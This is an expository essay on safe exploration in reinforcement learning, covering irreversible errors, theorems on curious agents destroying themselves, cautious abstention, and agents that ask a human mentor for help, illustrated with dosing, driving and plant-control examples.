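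The agent still has to try things. If it estimates a reward of 0.8 and a hypothesis in the set recommends twice the maximum dose with a predicted reward of 0.95, the agent has to test that hypothesis more than once. The theory also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, considers only the current round's reward, and guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. It removes the puzzle about untaken actions, but it does not give a hospital grounds to consider the software safer.

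### Moves that nobody makes

Game theorists ran into a similar problem. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. Some strategies include plans for situations that never arise, and a bad plan for such a situation doesn't make the player worse off.

A small game in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) shows what can go wrong. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Investing costs 1 and returns 2, and luck adds 0 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1. Under low redistribution the citizen keeps everything, so he expects 2 if he invests and 1 if he does not. Under high redistribution he gets 1, less the cost of any investment, so he does not invest. The government gets the citizen's payoff, plus ½ for fairness under high redistribution.

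| Redistribution | Citizen | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| High | Does not invest | 1½ |
| Low | Invests | 2 |
| Low | Does not invest | 1 |

The government would do best to choose low redistribution. But if it believes the citizen would not invest in either case, it expects 1 from low redistribution and 1½ from high, so it chooses high. The citizen does not invest, and the government gets the 1½ it expected. This is a Nash equilibrium if the citizen's plan is never to invest. The plan is foolish, but the citizen never has to carry it out under low redistribution.

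Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) handles such cases by assuming that players occasionally make mistakes, an idea now known as the trembling hand. Every move then has some positive probability, and a perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria with mistakes as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. If the government chooses low redistribution by accident 1% of the time, a citizen who plans not to invest under low redistribution loses 1 whenever it happens, so his best plan is to invest. A government that knows this expects a payoff of about 2 from low redistribution and about 1½ otherwise, so it chooses low redistribution.

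Like epsilon-exploration, the trembling hand in game theory gives every action a small probability, but the slips are only hypothetical. Players know one another's payoffs, so they can deduce what would follow a slip without anyone making one. A dosing system cannot deduce the effect of an untried dose on a kidney in this way.

In *Self-confirming equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine asked what players would believe if they learned only from experience. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given his beliefs, which must be correct only about what actually happens. Beliefs about untried moves may be false, and the players will see nothing that contradicts them. The government's belief about low redistribution can therefore last indefinitely, at a loss of ½ every round. Fudenberg and Levine themselves compared this to Rothschild's bandit problem. They also stated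 a theorem that, under certain conditions, a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium, but Kamada disproved it with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010).

There is some evidence that people lose a good deal through untested beliefs. In a standard bargaining experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine reported in 2009 that the losses proposers could have discovered only by experimenting were three to five times as large as responders' losses from knowingly turning money down.

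A false belief that makes a bad policy look good is easier to correct, because adopting the policy reveals the mistake. That helps little if the results are deaths. Fudenberg and Levine found that even in their economic examples, this kind of mistake can be the worse one when players are patient.

Patient players experiment more, but a little experimenting can mislead them. In another of the 2009 examples, two countries decide whether to offer foreign investors a monopoly. If both do, each has a total welfare of 3, counting the investor's profit. If only one refuses, all the investment goes to the other, and the one that refused gets 0. Refusing looks harmful, although each country would get 4 if both refused. Testing refusal in one country at a time would only confirm the false belief. Fudenberg and Levine also note that patient players learn what follows a single unusual move but can keep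 false beliefs about what follows two or more in a row. A doctor choosing a long series of doses has a similar problem, because the results of one unusual dose may reveal little about the effects of a second given straight afterwards.

### The companion premise that errors are recoverable

Trying every action makes sense only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. In their Heaven or Hell problem, an agent chooses between two actions that look the same at the start, but one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per round and each action is equally likely to be the better one, any agent can only guess, so over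 T rounds it earns T/2 less on average than if it had known the better action. No learning algorithm can solve this problem without some further assumption.

If every reward in a bandit lies between 0 and 1, a bad choice loses at most 1, and later good choices can make up for it. Liaw and Plaut observe that bounding the expected rewards is enough. A designer can scale any finite harm to fit this range, but total regret then doesn't distinguish a few severe harms from many minor ones. If a death scores 0, a good month scores 1, and a clot is one ten-thousandth as bad as a death, a regret of 7 could mean seven deaths or 70,000 clots.

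In a Markov decision process, bounded rewards are not enough to limit the loss from an error, because one action can spoil every later state. Many proofs therefore assume periodic resets, which return the agent to a starting state after each episode, as in a game or a simulator. An error can then ruin at most the rest of one episode. Other proofs assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so after an error it can always get back and loses only the reward it misses on the way.

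The always-act assumption relies on the agent being able to keep returning to every state. The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If the first use of a pump setting permanently wrecks the pump, the agent can never visit the other states again. The theorem is still true, but its conditions fail, so it does not guarantee convergence for that plant.

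Some definitions of regret make the premise even harder to see, because they compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent has reached and ignore the better states the reference policy might have reached instead. After a fatal crash no policy can do well, so the agent's regret from then on is zero. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful by this standard.

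### Which premises three real systems break

| Premise | Dosing system | Car | Plant controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a task action at every step | Fails: it can leave the dose to a doctor | Fails: it can hand over or pull in | Fails: it can return control to the old controller |
| Sometimes takes every action | Fails: the protocol bars some doses | Fails: it never steers at a pedestrian to see what happens | Fails: interlocks block some settings |
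| Bounded rewards | Holds only if somebody puts a finite price on a death | Same as for dosing | Reasonable for wasted energy, not for an explosion |
| Periodic resets | Each new patient is a fresh start for the software only | Holds in simulation, not on the road | Holds in simulation, not in the plant |
| Every state reachable from every other | Fails after a bleed in the brain | Fails after a fatal crash | Roughly holds in normal running, fails after a wrecked turbine |

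All three systems violate both parts of the always-act assumption, but the first part is harder to drop than it appears from the table. A car at motorway speed has no neutral action, since braking to a halt in its lane may be more dangerous than driving on. Holding a cooling system at its current setting is safe on a mild evening but may be unsafe when the load is rising.

Whether an error is recoverable depends partly on whether one considers the hospital or the patient. For the hospital, a dosing system is close to a bandit, because after one patient does badly, the next one arrives and the average result can improve. But the patient who had the bleed gets no second episode. A hospital that relies on the bandit theorems is therefore assuming that benefits to others can make up for harm to one person, which is an ethical judgement that does not follow from the mathematics.

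The plant controller comes closest to the models while it stays within its normal range. If a new fan speed lets a building warm up by a degree, the controller can change it back and the temperature will recover within the hour. Results about trying every action therefore apply fairly well to fan speeds in that range, but they do not show where the range ends.

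## The case for abstaining when harm cannot be undone

The case for exploring relied on benefits to later patients making up for a trial's losses, but some actions cause harm that nothing later can make up for. The case for abstaining starts from these actions. The simplest example is the Heaven or Hell problem introduced earlier, in which two actions look identical but one is good forever and the other is bad forever.

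### Heaven or Hell

The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the problem with two possible environments. In one, button A leads to Heaven and button B to Hell, and in the other it is the reverse. No policy can do well in both, so the pair is unlearnable. The essay calls it a big open question what an agent should do when there may be traps. In the general dilemma Plaut and colleagues describe, an agent cannot neglect an untried action because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it because it might lead to disaster.

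Suppose we add a third button that does nothing and gives a reward of 0 per round, while Heaven gives 1 and Hell gives −H. Guessing averages (1 − H)/2 per round, so doing nothing is better whenever H is greater than 1. An agent that does nothing still falls short of the best policy by 1 in every round, so its regret over T rounds is T. The guesser's average regret is T(1 + H)/2, which is about 500 times as much if H is 1,000. Neither agent learns anything, but the abstainer's regret does not depend on H.

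### Why an agent that must succeed everywhere is doomed

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines whether an agent can explore and survive if its goal is asymptotic optimality, which is much weaker than low regret. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and the value of its policy at any point is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, this value approaches with probability 1 the best value achievable from the agent's current position. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap between these two values approach zero.

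The theorem also requires the No Heaven assumption. In the true environment, the agent's value must not approach 1, so it can never reach a point after which its rewards stay near-perfect, though occasional perfect rewards are allowed. A hospital easily meets this condition, since no treatment works for everybody.

They use this to prove a "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, respond to it infinitely often with each course of action, of any fixed length, that a program can specify.

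The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent triples a dose seven times and never does it again, although the situation keeps coming up. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the eighth triple dose, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program can describe this environment, so the agent has to succeed in it too. The agent never gives the eighth triple dose, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. But in the second one it repeatedly passes up a value of 1 for a value that stays below 1 by some margin, which contradicts the claim that it is asymptotically optimal. For courses of several steps, the proof repeats this reasoning one step at a time.

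The step from there to destruction is short. Call an event accessible if some recurring situation gives the agent a course of action that would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε above zero. By the lemma, the agent follows that course over and over. After N separate attempts, the chance that the event still has not happened is at most

(1 − ε)^N,

which approaches zero. If ε is one in a thousand, this is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000. So, with probability 1, the event either happens or at some point becomes inaccessible. The proof works for any event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

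That word makes the second outcome sound worse than it sometimes is. Cohen and colleagues accept that it does not suit a chess program, which has no way of destroying itself to begin with. They have in mind a person or an autopilot, who would have to lose most other abilities to lose every means of self-destruction. A boiler controller is somewhere in between. If a relief valve opens before any setting can burst the boiler, the controller cannot cause a burst but can still do its job, so for equipment like this the theorem almost amounts to a reason to install relief valves.

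The theorem also doesn't specify when the harm will occur. The known asymptotically optimal agents explore less as they learn, so a plant might reach the end of its life before its controller destroyed it. But the harm can also occur in short runs. Cohen and colleagues simulated approximate versions of three such agents on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into the traps.

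### Agents that need not succeed everywhere

The result applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The lemma depends on the bizarre environment in which the eighth triple dose brings perfect health forever. If a designer excludes such environments, the theorem no longer applies. The agent is then no longer guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment, but few engineers would mind losing that guarantee.

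A reader made a similar point in the comments on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors. The reader argued that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without exploring as if the laws might. The author replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. That is true of many real decisions, but it does not follow from the theorem. For example, a doctor who cannot tell whether a new dose would cure or kill faces a problem like Heaven or Hell, even if she does not have to succeed in every computable environment.

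One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not find out and might be missing out on something enormous.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The alternative is to decide by expected value. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given their theorem, and illustrate it with a small example.

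Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward of 1, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to the reward of 1 starting at step i, for each i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as the reward at the step before.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 0. There is a 1/4 chance that it pays from the start, and the agent then gets 1 forever, which has a value of 1. Otherwise it gets 0 once and can return to action 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Exploring is therefore worth

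0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never exploring, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later starting steps had a total prior probability of only 1/204, so the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if any later start were certain to give the agent the full value of 1, trying again would be worth at most

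102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455.

That is less than 0.5, so another try is not worth the lost reward. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 150, the agent will never find out and will keep getting half the reward it could have had.

In this example, a failed try loses only one step's reward. Suppose instead that trying action 1 too early leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever. Trying it at step 0 is then worth 0.25, half the value of leaving it alone. The agent should now abstain, even though its beliefs about when action 1 gives a reward are the same as when it could go back and was right to explore.

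But the agent's caution is only as sound as its prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to almost any computable policy, even a poor one such as giving every patient half a tablet. The prior assigns a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the policy leads to zero reward forever. If that probability is 99%, the agent expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from departing, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from following it.

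Experience does not correct the mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the construction pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy, and then sends the agent to hell. Half-tablets give the same results in both environments, so after a million patients the agent is as sure as ever that a whole tablet would be a disaster.

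*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, eases the problem. A Thompson sampling agent repeatedly picks a possible environment at random, weighted by current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But the Thompson sampling agent was one of the three that fell into the traps on the grid, and the weak version of the destruction theorem applies to it. A hospital therefore cannot justify abstaining just by saying that its software maximises expected reward. It also needs evidence that the feared harm is likely enough to warrant the caution.

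### The choice to commit or abstain

Liaw and Plaut replace the prior over every environment with a simpler assumption, that similar situations give similar results. Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar cases. In each round it sees an input x, a list of n numbers describing the case, and chooses whether to abstain or to commit, which means following the policy. The length ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar the case is, and the most familiar case is at the origin, where x = 0. The inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The model makes four assumptions about rewards:

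- Abstaining always pays 0.
- Committing pays r(x), which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent sees the reward with some random noise.
- The reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so |r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.
- If the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have paid.

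Regret is measured against a policy that makes the better choice, committing or abstaining, for each input. For a dosing system, committing might mean giving the dose the software recommends, and abstaining might mean giving the standard dose, whose average result is scored as 0.

The first theorem concerns agents that always commit in the first round, as many standard bandit algorithms do. In a St Petersburg-style example, the distance ‖x‖ is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and the reward for committing is 1 − ‖x‖. Committing at a distance of 2ᵏ loses 2ᵏ − 1 compared with abstaining. This distance has probability 1/2ᵏ, so it adds 1 − 1/2ᵏ to the expected loss. There are infinitely many such terms, each at least 1/2, so the expected loss is infinite. Regret is never negative in any round, so good choices later cannot reduce the total.

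The general proof works the same way and requires the average distance of the inputs to be infinite. Liaw and Plaut add that it adapts easily to an agent that commits first with some fixed probability, or that abstains for a fixed number of rounds beforehand. Real patients, however, do not vary without limit. If the distances in the example stop at 2²⁰, or about a million, the expected loss from the first commitment is only about 20. But half of all first commitments lose just 1, so a few test cases would give little warning of the rare, enormous losses that make up most of the average.

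The second theorem shows that caution has limits too. Suppose there are T rounds, every input is at distance T from the origin, and two reward functions are equally likely. The reward for committing is always 1 under the first function and 1 − L‖x‖ under the second, which equals 1 − LT for every input the agent will see. The agent cannot tell which function is the true one until it commits.

An agent that never commits loses 1 in every round when committing is good, so its average regret is T/2. An agent that ever commits has a regret of at least LT − 1 when committing is bad, so its average regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. Mixing the two strategies gives an average regret no lower than the smaller of these amounts. Both grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, meaning regret that becomes negligible per round as T grows.

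In this proof, the inputs move further from familiar ones as the number of rounds increases. If that distance were fixed, a single bad commitment would cause a fixed loss, and enough later rounds could make up for it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that for this reason no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable. Whether an error is catastrophic depends on the number of rounds, so a death that ruins a trial of 100 patients becomes tolerable in a trial of a million. Anyone who thinks a death can never be made up for needs a different model, such as one with inescapable traps.

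### Learning inside a trusted region

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments where mistakes are tolerable. It sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin (about 9.2 for T = 10,000 rounds) and always abstains on inputs outside it. The worst payoff from committing inside the region is therefore about −9.2L, which is bad but not ruinous over so many rounds.

The algorithm divides the region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). In each bin it tracks the average reward from committing, m, and a margin of error, g, that shrinks as results come in. It commits unless

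m + g + L√n·w < 0.

The last term allows for differences in reward within a bin. The algorithm abandons a bin only when committing appears harmful even on a favourable reading of the evidence. Inside the region, it is therefore optimistic and tries things by default, and its caution comes almost entirely from where the boundary is.

Its expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

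where σ² measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region and the second is the cost of abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret is sublinear, because fewer and fewer inputs fall outside the growing region.

The guarantee weakens rapidly as n increases. Halving the average regret per round takes 8 times as many rounds with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten, and the logarithmic factors, ignored here, increase both numbers. The number of bins also grows quickly, from about 400 with one feature to about 27,000 with two for 10,000 patients, which leaves more bins than patients. Liaw and Plaut point out that the algorithm wastes information, because it does not use results from neighbouring bins and does not expand the trusted region when committing near the edge goes well.

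Simulations compared the cautious algorithm with a standard one that lacks caution, using one feature, up to 500,000 rounds and ten runs for each setting. The inputs came either from a normal distribution, where extreme values are rare, or from a Cauchy distribution, where they are fairly common. The reward for committing was either 1 for every input or 1 − |x|, which falls as x moves away from zero. The standard algorithm did well in three of the four combinations, including normal inputs with falling rewards. With Cauchy inputs and falling rewards it did terribly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit.

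Liaw and Plaut present these simulations as an aid to intuition, not as rigorous validation, and do not compare their algorithm with another risk-sensitive one. Caution made a decisive difference only when extreme inputs were both common and harmful. With Cauchy inputs and 500,000 rounds, about 5% of inputs fall outside the trusted region. If committing always yields a reward of 1, caution on those inputs forgoes about 24,000 units of reward, and the algorithm gets no sign that anything is wrong.

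### The cost of abstaining and the safety of the default

A real hospital would not see such a loss in its records either. When a harmful dose injures a patient, somebody can investigate the case, but patients whose dose was needlessly withheld just appear to have ordinary outcomes.

Abstention may also be very hard to reverse. Suppose an action gains 1 when it goes well and loses 10,000 in a catastrophe. It is worth taking only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,001. Showing this with 95% confidence by trial alone would take about 30,000 uses without a catastrophe. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, that many trials would cause about 30 catastrophes unless somebody stopped them early. That risk is a good reason not to start the trials, but without evidence from another source, a harmless action may stay forbidden indefinitely.

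Abstaining may itself be unsafe. Liaw and Plaut's model gives it a reward of exactly 0 for every input, but abstaining is also an action and can cause harm. If a car stops in a motorway lane, the driver behind may be unable to avoid it. If a ventilator pauses, a patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes.

The first theorem also applies with the actions reversed. Suppose carrying on always has reward 0 and stopping has reward 1 − L‖x‖. By the same calculation, an agent that always stops in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The theorem supports taking the action whose results are known, which is not always the one that looks like doing nothing. For a ventilator, the better default may be to keep the last settings on which the patient was stable. For a car, it may be to pull onto the hard shoulder, which requires several more seconds of driving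 in a situation the software has just classified as too unfamiliar to handle.

Developers therefore need evidence about the default action in the unusual situations where a system abstains, but most of what they know about it comes from ordinary ones. Thousands of uneventful stops on dry, open roads are weak evidence that stopping in a smoke-filled tunnel is safe. If neither driving on nor stopping has a known result there, the car still has to choose between two untried actions.

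## The case for asking a supervisor instead of trying

A system that has to choose between two untried actions could ask a mentor, which is what researchers call a supervisor, usually human, who can tell the system what to do in its current situation. In the Heaven or Hell problem, where one button leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, the agent needs to ask only once. The mentor names the right button and the agent presses it, without having to try the other.

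An agent learns less from a supervisor's answer than it would from an experiment. If a doctor tells the dosing software to give the standard dose to a patient with weak kidneys, the software learns what a doctor would choose for such a patient, but not what the higher dose would have done. Often this doesn't matter, because the software needs to know one good action, not the effects of all the bad ones. Doctors avoid a triple dose of an anticoagulant because of what they know about pharmacology and because other patients have bled, so asking a supervisor mostly saves the system from repeating experiments that other people have already done.

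### A small risk repeated many times

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. In each round it sees an input, such as a patient's chart, and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and does what she would do. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

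μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

This is a demanding standard. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To have a 99% chance, it would need a payoff of about 0.99999 per round. If the payoffs were added instead of multiplied, the agent with 0.999 per round would score 999 out of 1,000.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, whereas the usual goal in learning theory is only for average regret per round to approach zero. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it learns only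 from the mentor's answers.

For an answer about one patient to help with another, the two cases must have something in common. The model assumes "local generalization". If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Giving patient x the treatment the mentor would choose for patient x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two patients.

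### When occasional questions are not enough

The first result is that, even with this assumption, any algorithm whose rate of asking approaches zero will in some cases almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This is true even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

The proof divides a small risk among many small groups of cases. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is risky. A separate coin toss for each section decides which is which, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. With L = 1, the risk of the wrong action is 1 in 20,000 at the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges.

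Suppose the agent handles a million cases and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unknown, and they contain about 900,000 of the cases. The agent guesses wrong in about half of these, and each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Although no single decision is very dangerous, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

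The mentor's rule in this example has no pattern, so the agent can't work out the rest of it from a few answers. A real doctor's rule is usually simpler. Plaut and colleagues show that both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that meets either of two conditions:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension. This means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it has worked out the rule, even if an adversary chooses the cases.
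- The class has finite VC dimension, and the inputs are "smooth". With two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. Smoothness means that no narrow group of cases is too likely to come up.

Rules that give the higher dose to everyone above some weight meet the second condition but not the first. Their VC dimension is 1, because no such rule gives the higher dose to the lighter of two patients and the standard dose to the heavier. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing patients whose weights fall between those of the heaviest patient known to need the standard dose and the lightest known to need the higher one. Patients do not arrive in that order, and the smoothness assumption rules out such sequences.

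These are the same conditions under which an agent can learn when no mistake is catastrophic. So with a mentor and local generalization, the danger of catastrophe doesn't further restrict what is learnable in principle.

But the guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If her payoff is 0.999 per round, an agent that matches her perfectly still has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

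### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

A hospital wants its patients to recover, not only to avoid disasters, and each treatment affects the patient's later condition. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes with irreversible changes, no resets and infinitely many states. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the total reward each would earn. If the agent ends up in Hell and the mentor in Heaven, the agent's regret grows in every later round.

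An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then searches the mentor's stored answers for the most similar state in which she chose that action. If the distance between that state and the current one is at most ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what she would do, and stores the answer. If the mentor has never shown it the proposed action, the agent has no state to compare and always asks.

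Similarity depends on how the designer describes a state. In the paper's example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization might fail with a description that used size alone, and a good description would have to place the two spots far apart.

The proof reduces the problem to ordinary learning in three steps:

1. Take a standard algorithm that expects to learn the correct action after every round, but let it learn only from randomly chosen rounds in which the agent asks the mentor. If it asks k times on average in T rounds, the bound on its mistakes is T/k times the bound for k rounds with full feedback.
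2. Add the rule about unfamiliar states. Any remaining mistake then happens within ε of a state in which the mentor chose the same action, so it adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.
3. Turn the bound on risk into a bound on lost reward. The agent never sees the payoffs, so the bound in the second step holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that represent the chance of moving into a good or bad state. If the total added risk is at most R, the agent earns at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor. This covers both the loss from reaching worse states than she would and the loss from choosing worse actions in them.

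If n numbers describe each state, the best choice of ε and k makes both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is below 1, so the number of questions per round and the reward lost per round both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. With one feature and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes. Each adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk, for a total of about 3%. The agent asks about 32,000 questions and earns at most about 32,000 less than the mentor, out of a possible million.

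With ten features, the same formula gives about 530,000 questions, so the agent asks in more than half of all rounds. Halving the rate of asking takes 16 times as many rounds with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten. This is because the agent needs an answer close to every state, and the number of answers required grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with no answers, and they suggest that existing data could supply many of them in advance.

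The researchers say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Besides the number of questions it asks, it requires the agent to measure distances between states perfectly. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Missed detections matter most here, because an agent that wrongly considers a state familiar doesn't ask, and the mentor has no chance to correct the mistake.

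### Doing better than the mentor

This agent also does not learn from its own results. Except when it is following the mentor directly, it takes only actions she has shown it in similar states. If every doctor gives the standard dose to patients with weak kidneys, the agent will always do the same, and its regret will be zero even if the higher dose would have been better.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that can learn to do better than its mentor. In every state, the mentor must avoid actions that permanently lower the reward achievable in the long run, and must take one of the best long-term actions with more than some minimum probability. Her other choices can be random. For instance, a doctor who picks the best of several safe doses only 6% of the time would meet a 5% minimum.

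The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the mentor behaves. It uses Thompson sampling, acting on one randomly picked hypothesis at a time. Before taking an action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on its list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action counts as safe, because the mentor never takes unsafe actions. If not, the agent delegates by letting the mentor act and watching what she does.

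This agent can take an action in a state after seeing the mentor take it there once, because that rules out every hypothesis under which she never would. Other evidence can rule out those hypotheses too, so the agent can sometimes infer that an action is safe without having seen her take it. Cohen and colleagues' description of the agent as taking only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state is therefore too narrow. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, which leaves a small chance that it will drop the true one.

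The agent needs little help from its supervisor. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on delegations grows only tenfold, while the bound on regret grows a thousandfold. However, the constants in these bounds increase steeply with the number of hypotheses. Kosoy's proof also requires a finite number of states, so that an agent that runs for long enough can return to states it has already seen. This assumption fits a hospital poorly, because no two patients are exactly the same.

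Mentee, an agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem about curiosity and destruction, considers every computable environment, so it does not need a finite list of states. It also has a separate set of beliefs about the mentor's policy. Mentee explores only by handing control to the mentor, and it is more likely to do this when it expects that watching her for one or more steps would shift its beliefs further. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can't keep expecting large shifts, and with probability 1 its chance of deferring approaches zero.

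The rest of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward. It eventually performs as well as the mentor, and possibly better. This requires that the mentor's true policy be among those Mentee considers and that people can trust her not to cause the harm they fear, but she does not have to be close to optimal.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on the grid of traps described earlier. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to her on about 6.7% of steps and, averaged over 20 runs, earned more than the mentor or any of the three agents that explored for themselves. A mentor who moves at random is easy to beat, but the test shows that a mentor can be useful just by knowing how to avoid traps.

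Mentee's ability to outperform the mentor comes with a risk. Cohen and colleagues guarantee that its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but not that the agent is safe overall. If Mentee wrongly infers from other patients that a high dose will help someone with weak kidneys, it may give that dose without asking, because it treats the choice as exploitation rather than exploration.

The supervisor could instead veto dangerous actions as the agent proposes them. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee when the supervisor can recognise the danger. But they worry that she may never have taken some dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if a machine proposed it. If she chooses the actions herself, she doesn't have to judge sequences she would never have thought of.

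None of these designs settles what to do about a dose that no doctor would give. The agent from 2025 never gives it. Kosoy's agent treats it as unsafe, and if it is the best dose, the mentor fails the second condition and the guarantee no longer applies. Mentee might give it, but based on an untested prediction. A mentor can pass on what people know about an action, but if nobody knows what it does, finding out requires a trial or some other source of evidence.

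### Whether the mentor can answer in time

In all these models, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. That is reasonable for a daily dose, which a doctor can often review over several hours. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer. Remote staff are therefore most useful to a car that can stop and wait, while a safety driver has to notice the problem and take over without being asked.

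The models also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. But the agent asks fewer questions as it learns, and a doctor who hears from it only a few times a year may get out of practice. The cases it still sends her will be the strangest ones, which she may never have seen either, so her answers could become less reliable.

Many machines may ask for help at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed responses and added to congestion.

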